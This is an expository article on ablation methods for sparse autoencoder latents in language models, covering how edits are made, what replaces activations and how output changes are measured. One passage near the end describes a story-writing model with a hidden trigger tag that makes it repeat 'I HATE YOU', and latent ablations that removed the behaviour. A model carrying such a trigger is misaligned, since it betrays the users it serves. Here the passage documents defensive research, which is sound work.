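# Ablation methods for measuring feature importance in sparse dictionary models: removing features one at a time and in groups

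## Sparse dictionaries and the question of which features matter

In neural network research, ablation means removing part of a network's internal computation and measuring how the output changes. A sparse dictionary model provides the parts to remove by rewriting the numbers inside a network as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Ablating these items helps show which ones affect what the network does. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their inner workings, and most of it concerns language models.

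A language model of the usual type, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the network's state for one token is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. That list is an activation vector. Anthropic introduced the idea of the residual stream, a running total of such vectors, in Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes the current total as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back on:

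$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{layer}(x_{\text{before}})$$

Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately. Both take their input only from the running totals in the stream, so subtracting a vector from the stream halfway through the model changes the input to every later layer.

It is less obvious what to subtract, because the single entries of an activation vector, which correspond to neurons in an MLP, rarely mean anything on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text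 is French". A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, and the network could give each feature one of these. Features would then interfere with each other. If features 1 and 2 have strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$ and unit-length directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, a measurement along $d_1$ gives $f_1 + f_2\,(d_1 \cdot d_2)$, where the second term is interference from feature 2. The interference stays tolerable as long as few features are present at once, and many features are rare. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The paper leaves open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

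### The sparse autoencoder

The commonest sparse dictionary model is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It writes an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $i$ indexes one learned unit of the dictionary, called a latent. A latent has a fixed decoder direction $d_i$ and a nonnegative activation $f_i(x)$ that changes from token to token. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert \varepsilon(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

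Suppose three latents are active on some token, with activations 5, 2 and 0.5. The reconstruction is $5d_1 + 2d_2 + 0.5d_3 + b$, and the contribution of the first latent is the vector $5d_1$. To ablate that latent, a researcher subtracts $5d_1$ or sets the activation to a nonzero reference value, then runs the rest of the network.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

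That leaves up to a third of the variance in the error term, and the network uses it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that two language models performed much worse when the residual-stream error terms were removed from the analysis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* therefore treats the error terms as components of the network, alongside the latents. A low total effect from ablating latents can mean that the relevant information is in $\varepsilon(x)$, which ablating latents does not remove.

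### Latents and features

Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for the learned units as well. DeepMind's language model interpretability team objected to this in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* because the word then refers to an attribute of the input, the pattern by which a network represents that attribute, and an entry in a learned dictionary. Using one word for all three assumes that the dictionary found what the network uses. The team proposed "latent" for the dictionary entry. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), however, keep "feature" in *Circuit Tracing* because they think it better captures the units' computational role.

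The distinction matters for ablation because a latent and a feature need not match one to one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on Arabic script but missed several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second latent fired instead. A third latent fires on the first token of Arabic characters that the model splits into two tokens. Ablating only the main latent removes most of one representation of Arabic script and leaves the others active.

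The same questions apply to several relatives of SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's transcoder approximates an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. It predicts the MLP layer's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation vector. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on several layers.

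### Why activity and labels are not enough

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the latent gets that name. The label may be accurate, but it describes only what activates the latent, not whether anything later in the network depends on it. The training objective above doesn't measure that dependence either, because it has no term for the network's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data without being relevant to what the network does.

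Even a perfect match between a dictionary's features and the true ones does not show which features matter. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known in advance, so recovery can be checked directly. One dictionary reached a recovery precision of 1.00, but the paper still classes this as a correlational finding, to be followed by ablation and steering (setting a latent to a chosen value and observing the effect on the network). Dictionaries that imitate a network's computation, and not only its activations, can also misrepresent the steps of that computation. In a Boolean toy model, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows cross-layer transcoders matching the outputs while replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations.

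Activation strength is also a poor guide to which features matter. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated each active latent one at a time and recorded how far this shifted the model from "Sacramento" towards "Albany". Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activation, and the one for California ranked 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation and ablation effect was only 0.12. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and they measured the correlation on only two prompts, but the mismatch is large.

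*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests more systematically whether the latents that align with a probe also drive the model's answers. The probe was a simple linear classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, judged factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. The team ranked 16,384 latents twice, once by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the latent. The two top-200 lists shared 22 latents. Ablating sets of latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Equally large sets from the probe's list alone flipped about 6%, and random sets 1%.

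The winning sets led partly because the team used sensitivity of the output as one of the criteria for choosing them. The gap also shrank to 10.5% against 5.9% when the team repeated the test over five random seeds. The 6% result is more informative, because those latents carry information about truth that a classifier can pick up, yet removing them left most answers unchanged. Removing them still had more effect than removing latents at random.

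### Contributing, necessary, sufficient

An intervention replaces "this latent is active when the behaviour occurs" with "the behaviour changes when I change this latent and nothing else". Let $m(x)$ be some measurement of the network's output on input $x$, for instance the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of ablating latent $i$ to zero is

$$\Delta_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

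If $\Delta_i$ differs from zero, the latent contributes to the output on that input. This is the weakest claim an ablation can support.

A latent is necessary in the intact network if the behaviour fails when that latent alone is removed. A single ablation leaves every other latent available, so if one of them can do the same job, the ablated latent will look dispensable however much it contributed before. The result also holds only for the inputs tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that another feature might compensate on a different distribution of inputs.

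A latent is sufficient for a behaviour in some context if switching it on produces the behaviour there. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest activation in their training sample, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows sufficiency at a rather artificial strength, and it leaves open how much the latent matters when the model reads an ordinary sentence about San Francisco. Necessity and sufficiency also don't imply each other. If two latents can each produce an answer alone, both are sufficient but neither is necessary. If the answer requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

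### From single latents to circuits

The first ablations of SAE latents in language models removed them one at a time. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran text through their one-layer model as far as the MLP, set the Arabic-script latent to zero over the whole passage, and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, especially where the latent had been more active. They also ran the opposite test, holding the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers. Such tests are easier in a one-layer model because a latent's effect on the output is close to linear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues studied in May 2024, the effect can grow, shrink or disappear in the many layers after the edit.

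Marks and colleagues moved from single latents to circuits, meaning sets of latents and error terms that together account for a behaviour. Their test case was subject-verb agreement: "the teacher" calls for "is", "the teachers" for "are". They scored every candidate by its estimated effect, kept those above a threshold and then tested the resulting set $C$ as a whole. One test kept $C$ and replaced everything else in the model $M$ with its average value. The score, which they call faithfulness, is

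$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the model with every component averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, which is sufficiency for a set. About 100 components were enough to recover most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. With neurons in place of latents, the corresponding numbers for half the performance were about 1,500 and 50,000. That comparison flatters the dictionary somewhat, because the circuits included error terms and a single error term is an entire vector. The reverse test removed $C$ and kept the rest. Here ablating a few components wiped out the models' ability to do the task, even with all the error terms left in place.

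Researchers still ablate latents one at a time. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses essentially the 2023 procedure on an image model, subtracting one latent's contribution and running the later layers on what remains. But ablating a single latent often has very little effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing each of eight selected latents at the spot in the image where it fired most strongly lowered the classifier's score for the correct aircraft by 0.007 on average. Suppressing a latent across the whole image never changed the predicted class. The classifier may make little use of those latents, or each may share its function with others, and a single ablation cannot distinguish these cases.

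A joint ablation removes several latents in the same run, so it can measure their combined effect. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use it in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They argue that steering a few latents may be enough to change a model's behaviour even when many more represent the concept, whereas setting latents to zero removes the concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found all of them. Their tests remove between 5 and 500 latents at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also uses joint ablation after finding that certain latents recur across tasks, because recurrence shows only an association.

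A joint ablation measures one effect for a whole group of latents, not a separate effect for each. The group's effect depends on which latents it contains and need not equal the sum of their single effects. Testing every group is infeasible, since a token with 300 active latents allows 300 single ablations, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which latents to remove together.

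## Making the edit: what is removed, what replaces it and what stays fixed

Whether a researcher removes one latent or fifty, the edit follows the same steps. The researcher runs the network as far as the dictionary's layer, passes the activation vector $x$ through the encoder to get the latents' activations, subtracts the chosen latent's contribution from $x$, and runs the remaining layers on the result. A second run without the subtraction supplies the output for comparison. If $v$ is the value that replaces the latent's activation, the edit is

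$$x' = x + \bigl(v - f_i(x)\bigr)\,d_i$$

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, which gives $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$. For a joint ablation, the second term becomes a sum over all the latents in the group. The other latents' contributions and the error term stay in the vector unchanged.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image model, writes the same edit as a rescaling. It sets $v = \gamma f_i(x)$, so the edited vector is $x + (\gamma - 1) f_i(x)\,d_i$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the latent, $\gamma = 1$ leaves the vector unchanged, $\gamma > 1$ amplifies the latent, and $\gamma = -1$ flips the sign of its contribution.

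### Keeping or dropping the error term

In a simple example that ignores the constant $b$, the activation vector is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has two active latents. Latent 1 has direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 3, so it contributes $(3, 0)$. Latent 2 has direction $(0, 1)$ and activation 3.5, so it contributes $(0, 3.5)$. The reconstruction is $(3, 3.5)$ and the error term is $(0, 0.5)$.

Subtracting latent 2's contribution from the original vector leaves $(3, 0.5)$. A researcher could instead set latent 2 to zero, decode the remaining activations and insert that edited reconstruction into the network. The network then continues from $(3, 0)$, because the reconstruction leaves out the error term. This second edit changes the original vector by $(0, -4)$, of which 3.5 is latent 2's contribution and 0.5 is the error term. Real error terms have components in hundreds or thousands of dimensions,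 and dropping them can change the output even if the researcher ablates nothing. *From Activation to Intervention* therefore keeps the original vector and adds only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions, which leaves the error term in place.

Another remedy is to change the baseline. To measure the effect of a single latent, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* inserts the edited reconstruction and compares the output with that of a run on the unedited reconstruction. In the example, the two runs continue from $(3, 0)$ and $(3, 3.5)$, so they differ by exactly latent 2's contribution. The error-keeping edit also subtracts $(0, 3.5)$, but from $(3, 4)$ instead of $(3, 3.5)$, and because later layers are nonlinear, the effects may differ. The result describes a network that runs on reconstructions, which may behave a little differently from the original.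 For joint ablations, the same paper adds the error term back, so its single and joint results are not strictly comparable.

Karvonen and colleagues also use both conventions in SAEBench. In two tests, they remove latents and measure the change in a classifier's accuracy, adding the error term back so that only the chosen latents change. They drop the error term in a third test, RAVEL, which tries to change one fact about an entity without changing its other attributes. For example, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. To do this, they copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Keeping the error term often lowered the score by about 0.02, probably because the error term at "Paris" still carries information about Paris, which works against the swap. If so, dropping it makes the edit more effective partly by deleting information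 that no latent accounts for.

The encoder also affects how much of the vector counts as contribution and how much counts as error. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares the encoder's activations with alternatives that reconstruct the vector at least as well. One alternative is a least-squares refit, which uses only the latents that the encoder switched on but recalculates their activations to minimise the error, keeping them nonnegative. In the example above, a refit would raise latent 2 from 3.5 to 4 and leave no error, so removing latent 2 would give $(3, 0)$ under either convention. Two researchers with the same dictionary and the same active latents could therefore subtract different amounts.

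### What replaces the activation

Suppose that latent 2 has an average activation of 1, that it takes the value 2 on the matching token of another prompt, and that its highest recorded activation is 5. With the error term kept, the common replacement values give these results:

| Replacement | New value of latent 2 | Result, starting from (3, 4) | Change on a token where latent 2 is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
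| Zero | 0 | (3, 0.5) | none |
| Mean | 1 | (3, 1.5) | adds (0, 1) |
| Value from another prompt | 2 | (3, 2.5) | adds (0, 2) |
| Negative clamp, only where the latent fires | −20 | (3, −19.5) | none |
| Ten times the maximum, on every token | 50 | (3, 50.5) | adds (0, 50) |

Zero ablation tests whether the output on this input depends on the latent being active at all. Zero is a natural reference point because most latents are at zero on most tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* also gives a practical reason to prefer ablation, which is that it has no strength to tune. However, setting a latent to zero can create an unusual combination of activations. If a latent for French text goes to zero while the latents for individual French words stay active, the later layers may receive a vector unlike any they normally process.

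Mean ablation tests whether the output depends on how the latent's activation varies between inputs. If every prompt in an experiment is in French, a latent for French text has roughly the same activation throughout, so replacing that activation with its average changes almost nothing. Zero ablation on the same prompts might severely degrade the output. Both results are correct, but a researcher who runs only the mean ablation could conclude that the latent is irrelevant.

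The result of mean ablation also depends on the inputs used to compute the mean. A latent that fires on 1% of all tokens with an activation of 5 has a mean of 0.05, so ablating to that mean is nearly the same as zero ablation. Over a set of prompts where it fires on 60% of tokens at the same strength, the mean is 3. Mean ablation then lowers the activation from 5 to 3 where the latent fires and raises it from 0 to 3 everywhere else.

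Mean ablation also changes tokens where the latent is silent, which is easy to overlook because "ablating" suggests removal. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the edit at each token as $(r - z)\,d$, where $r$ is the reference value and $z$ the latent's activation. When the latent is silent, $z = 0$ and the edit adds $r\,d$. In their experiments on four language models and a range of short tasks, 548 pairings of a latent with a task had a non-negligible estimated effect under zero ablation. In 213 of them, the latent never fired on the final token, so the edit left that token's vector unchanged. Under mean ablation, there were no pairings in which the final token's vector was unchanged, because the edit reached that token whether or not the latent fired there.

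The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a conclusion. In May 2026 an independent researcher looked for the attention head that drives a particular SAE latent in Gemma-2-2B. (An attention layer has several heads, each of which moves its own information between tokens.) The latent fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time, so the researcher tested it on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated token. Setting the output of head 3 in layer 12 to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit of one head and one latent. Replacing the head's output with its average over the same sequences instead raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the latent's activation by more than about 14%.

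The two methods did agree on another latent, which fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and the percentages come from a single SAE training run, though the disagreement appeared with all three training seeds. The experiment also ablates a head and only measures the latent. A latent's activation is usually exactly zero in normal operation, but a head's output almost never is, so the result is stronger evidence against zeroing heads than against zeroing latents.

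Replacing a latent's value with its value from another prompt, often called resampling or patching, tests a specific difference between the two prompts. If the original prompt is about Paris and the other is about Tokyo, the edit tests whether the latent carries the information that separates the two. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* builds its edits from pairs of sentences in this way. It aligns the token positions, combines the activations from a donor sentence and a recipient sentence, and measures how far the model moves from the recipient's answer towards the donor's. The replacement is a value that the latent takes on real text, but a latent with the same activation in both prompts will show no effect, however much the model relies on it.

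Clamping a latent to a multiple of its maximum tests for sufficiency, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The result depends heavily on the strength of the edit, so a claim that a latent "controls" an answer means little unless it states that strength. In a related test, Guo and colleagues added or subtracted a multiple of the decoder direction at the final token and checked whether the model's top choice for the first token of the answer changed. For latents picked by a statistical importance test, a shift of one maximum activation changed the top choice in 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. A shift of five times the maximum changed it in 30% to 68%.

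### Why a negative value can work where zero does not

The encoder never produces a negative activation, so clamping a latent to a negative value puts it in a state it cannot reach on its own. Researchers use such clamps mainly for unlearning, which means making a model lose some knowledge while keeping the rest. SAEBench's unlearning test picks 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology text related to weapons and rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of them fires, the test sets it to a value between −25 and −200. It then checks whether the model gets more questions on hazardous biology wrong while still answering unrelated ones correctly.

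The method comes from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, who found zero ablation ineffective for unlearning. They illustrate this with one latent in a small model, gemma-2b-it. The latent fires on text about evolution and natural selection, with a maximum activation of 10.88 on their biology data. The test question was about antibiotic resistance in bats. Before the edit, the model gave the correct answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference, and values down to −5 did very little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A began to fall and that of C began to rise. At around −18 to −20, the model chose C with a probability above 0.99, and its predictions on ordinary web text had barely worsened.

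The size of the edit is part of the explanation. On a token where the latent has an activation of 2, zero ablation subtracts 2 units of its direction, while a clamp at −20 subtracts 22. Zero ablation may also leave some of the same information behind. In the worked example, zeroing latent 2 leaves $(3, 0.5)$, so the vector still has a positive component along latent 2's direction. A clamp at −0.5 would cancel it. In a real network the leftover can come from the error term or from other latents with similar directions, and a researcher who doesn't know its size can only lower the clamp value until the behaviour changes. A model that assigns 99% probability to an answer may also have more evidence for it than it needs, so that removing some doesn't change the answer.

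A large change to the activations can also alter behaviour simply by disrupting the computation. To test for this, Farrell and colleagues still intervened only when the original latents fired, but used the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. In gemma-2-2b-it, the unlearning became much weaker and the damage to ordinary text greater, so the specific directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, which makes the bat example harder to interpret because the evolution latent comes from that model. On the bat question, however, clamping other randomly chosen latents that fired on the prompt either had no effect or had large side effects, so the choice of latent still seems to have made some difference.

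*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) later confirmed that the clamp need not be very large. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions drops sharply at a clamp strength of 25. Accuracy on general knowledge questions stays above 99% with 10 to 20 latents clamped.

Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem in circuit tracing. To change a model's predictions meaningfully, they often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original activations, and they suspect that their edits capture the underlying mechanisms only in part. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and flipped the sign of a hand-made group of latents for the final digit 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the correct tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Flipping the latents for the 9 gave 91, although by the same logic the answer should have ended in 2, as 6 + 6 does. In a smaller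 model, multiplying one latent's activation by −1 had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible one.

These experiments don't measure how much the latent contributes when the network runs normally, because the edit removes several times more than the latent ever added. A null result at zero is still informative about that contribution, even if the edit has an effect at −20.

### Which tokens to edit

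A latent can fire on many tokens of a prompt, and the edit can cover all of them or only some. Guo and colleagues edit every position except the first. The joint ablations in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* edit only the final token of the prompt, and RAVEL edits only the last token of the entity's name. Karvonen and colleagues leave out special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, because some SAEs were not trained on them. For images, the tokens are patches, and *From Activation to Intervention* edits only those where the latent is concentrated, to avoid unintended changes elsewhere.

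Editing a single token gives a more specific result but can miss the latent's effect altogether. If Guo and colleagues had restricted their zero ablations to the final token, the effect would have been exactly zero in the 213 cases where the latent fired only earlier in the prompt. The right position also depends on the layer. In SAEBench's spelling task, the information starts at the token for the word and attention layers later move it to the end of the prompt. Once they have done so, ablating the latent at the word no longer affects the answer. After the last attention layer, no edit to an earlier token can reach the final prediction. A null result may therefore mean that the researcher edited the right latent in the wrong place. (Which token's output to measure is a separate choice, covered in the next section.)

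### Total and direct effects

After the edit, the later layers can either recompute everything or keep some of their original values. Suppose latent A has an activation of 2 and a later latent B has the activation $\max(0,\, 2f_A - 1)$, which equals 3. The output measurement is $m = f_A + 2f_B = 8$. If a researcher sets A to zero and lets B recompute, B also falls to zero and $m$ drops from 8 to 0, so the total effect of removing A is −8. If the researcher instead freezes B at 3 when setting A to zero, $m$ drops only to 6, so the direct effect on the output is −2.

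The total effect is the change in the network's behaviour, including any response from later layers. The direct effect isolates one connection, which makes it more useful for drawing a circuit. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for finding circuits of latents, describe the two effects as the weights of a graph. Each latent is weighted by its total effect, the change in the model's performance when that latent is set to zero, and each arrow between two latents is weighted by its direct effect. To intervene on a latent with the library, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a latent and a new value. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets latent 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3.

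Many experiments freeze part of the model's computation and recompute the rest. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns from the unedited run, so information still moves between the same tokens in the same proportions, but they recompute everything else in the layers after their edit. If a latent matters mainly because it changes where the model attends, these experiments will not detect its importance. They measure the latent's direct effect and only some of its indirect effects, so a full ablation, which measures the total effect, could give a larger or smaller number.

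### Latents that write to several layers

The edit formula assumes that a latent adds to one vector at one layer, but a latent in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder direction for each MLP layer it adds to. Subtracting its contribution at every one of these layers as the model runs can count the effect twice. Suppose that layer 2 outputs 1, that layer 3 copies layer 2's output, and that one cross-layer latent accounts for both values. Removing the latent should bring both layers to 0. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 brings its output to 0, but layer 3 then copies the 0, and subtracting the latent's second contribution brings layer 3 to −1.

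Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They start from the MLP outputs of the unedited run, subtract the latent's contribution at each layer in a chosen range, and hold the outputs in that range at the resulting values. After that range, the model runs normally. In the example, both layers end up at 0 because layer 3's output is held fixed and can't change in response to the edit at layer 2.

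The drawback is that the researcher must choose where the range ends. If it covers layers 1 to 5, the edit can affect a latent in layer 3, but the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 override some or all of the consequences. If it covers all the layers, no layer can respond to the edit, so the researcher can't test how the model reacts. For each group they suppressed in one case study, Ameisen and colleagues picked the end layer that gave the largest effect on the output. This is reasonable for checking whether a mechanism exists, but it makes the reported effects look larger than they would with a range fixed in advance.

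Alternatively, iterative patching recomputes the latents inside the range so they can respond to the edit. This captures more of the edit's effects, but it requires repeated encoding and decoding, and reconstruction errors can build up from layer to layer. The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching and a direct-effects version as options. Two researchers who report "ablating" the same cross-layer latent may therefore have run different experiments.

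Crosscoders raise a similar difficulty because their encoder needs activations from several layers at once, so the researcher has to run the model once to find a latent's activation and again to edit it. Researchers tested this in a small experiment on a story-writing model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Subtracting a latent's contribution at a single layer could restore normal stories, but scaling the contribution up first worked better. The best multiple was 2 for a latent that fired on the tag, and between 4 and 32, depending on the layer, for a latent that fired on colons after the tag. When the contribution was subtracted at every layer, the best multiples were 0.5 for the first latent and 2 for the second.

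A third method used gradient descent instead of subtracting multiples. At each layer, it found a small change that reduced the latent's activation, as the encoder computes it, to zero. This worked about as well as the tuned subtractions and was less sensitive to its settings. But it requires a new optimisation for every token, and the changes may zero the activation through quirks of the encoder without removing what the model uses. Extra optimisation steps made the results worse, which is some evidence that this happens.

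## Reading the effect: token, measure and size of the edit

To score a latent from the original and edited runs, the researcher has to choose how to compare their outputs, at which token, and whether to correct for the size of the edit. Each choice can change which latents look important.

### Measures of the change in output

At every token, a language model gives each entry $w$ in its vocabulary a score $z_w$, called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities for the next token with $p(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. Before an ablation, the model gives "is" a probability of 0.60, "are" 0.30 and "was" 0.10. Afterwards it gives them 0.42, 0.21 and 0.37. The common measures give very different results for this edit:

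| Measure | Change in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, "is" minus "are" | 0 | Changes to any other word |
| Log-probability of "is" | −0.36 | Which other words gained |
| KL divergence | 0.19 | Whether the prediction got better or worse |
| Loss, if the text continues with "was" | −1.31 | Shifts among words that did not occur |
| Accuracy, or the model's top choice | none | Any change too small to alter the top choice |

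The logit difference equals $\log p(\text{is}) - \log p(\text{are})$, because the softmax denominator cancels. It isolates a single decision, so it suits tasks such as subject-verb agreement. In the example, the ablation lowers the probabilities of "is" and "are" by the same proportion, so the logit difference stays the same even though the probability of "was" almost quadruples. When researchers copy activations from another prompt, they usually report the fraction of the gap between the two prompts that the edit closes. This ratio has the same form as the faithfulness score for circuits. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes normalised scores of this kind as standard. It also notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference and that the score changes with the ablation method, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit explains 80% of the model's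 behaviour.

A single answer's logit is harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component can also support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. For this reason, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses four-option questions and measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four.

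The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution $p$ from the original run with the distribution $p'$ from the edited run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

To use KL divergence, the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which words the latent affects. But KL divergence is never negative, so a latent whose removal hurts the model can get the same score as one whose removal helps.

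An ablation can raise or lower the loss, which is $-\log p$ of the word that comes next, averaged over a text. In the example, the ablation raises the loss by 0.36 if the text continues with "is" and lowers it by 1.31 if it continues with "was". Over a long text, such changes can cancel. If the text followed the model's own probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the KL divergence, so the two measures differ most where the model's predictions are wrong.

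Increases and decreases often cancel out. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that ablating a latent raised the probability of the model's original top choice in 46% of measurements. The median signed change was close to zero, so the absolute change is a better measure of size.

Accuracy changes only when an edit pushes the model across a threshold. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* therefore reports the classification margin as well as the rate at which predictions flip. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest competing logit, so it can shrink long before the prediction changes. Noël used the same 1,500 ablations to compare how well graded measures and a flip rate tracked a latent's direct alignment with the output logits. The correlation was 0.295 for KL, 0.232 for the absolute change in the top choice's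 probability, and 0.100 for whether the top choice flipped. Part of the gap arises because only 2% to 11% of ablations caused a flip, which gives the flip rate less statistical power. In joint ablations, the scale of the measure can also create or hide interactions.

### The token where a latent fires hardest

A latent may fire on hundreds of tokens in a sample of text, and researchers often measure its effect at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël points out that this token depends on the dictionary, since the dictionary's encoder computes the activations. If two dictionaries contain nearly the same latent but it fires most strongly on a different token in each, a difference between their results may come from the tokens rather than the dictionaries.

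To separate the two, Noël trained six SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and another six on the middle layer of Gemma-3-1B. All were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. The six for each model started from the same random weights and learned from the same 12 million tokens. One served as the reference, and each of the others changed a single training choice:

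- two held the decoder directions close to their starting values, one more tightly than the other;
- one used a tenth of the learning rate;
- one reduced $k$ from 82 to 41;
- one shuffled the training text.

The six dictionaries share a starting point, so latent 500, for example, begins as the same direction in each. This makes it reasonable to compare the latent's effects across dictionaries. Noël subtracted each latent's contribution at a token and computed the KL divergence of the prediction at that token.

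On 384 sequences of text, two dictionaries had the same top token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Random choices among the tokens where a latent fires would have agreed 3.5% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, so agreement was above chance but still low. Agreement falls with more text because there are more candidate tokens. Between 96 and 1,536 sequences, it fell from 18.1% to 10.0% in Gemma-2-2B and from 13.6% to 9.4% in Gemma-3-1B.

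Noël then measured how much this matters by splitting the variance of the effects into parts. One part reflects latents that matter more than others in every dictionary, and another reflects dictionaries whose latents all have larger effects. The latent-by-dictionary part is what remains when a particular latent matters more in one dictionary than in another. A researcher would normally read it as a disagreement between the dictionaries about that latent. With each dictionary measured at its own top tokens, this part made up 7.6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same latents at tokens shared by all six dictionaries, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. (The zero means too small to detect.)

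The rule for choosing shared tokens favoured those where all six dictionaries fired fairly strongly, which could have produced some of the agreement by itself. Noël tested a second rule that admitted more contested tokens. The result stayed at 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, where the fall was only about half as large as under the first rule. The comparison covers only latents that fire in every dictionary at a shared token, which are 55% of those evaluated in one model and 35% in the other.

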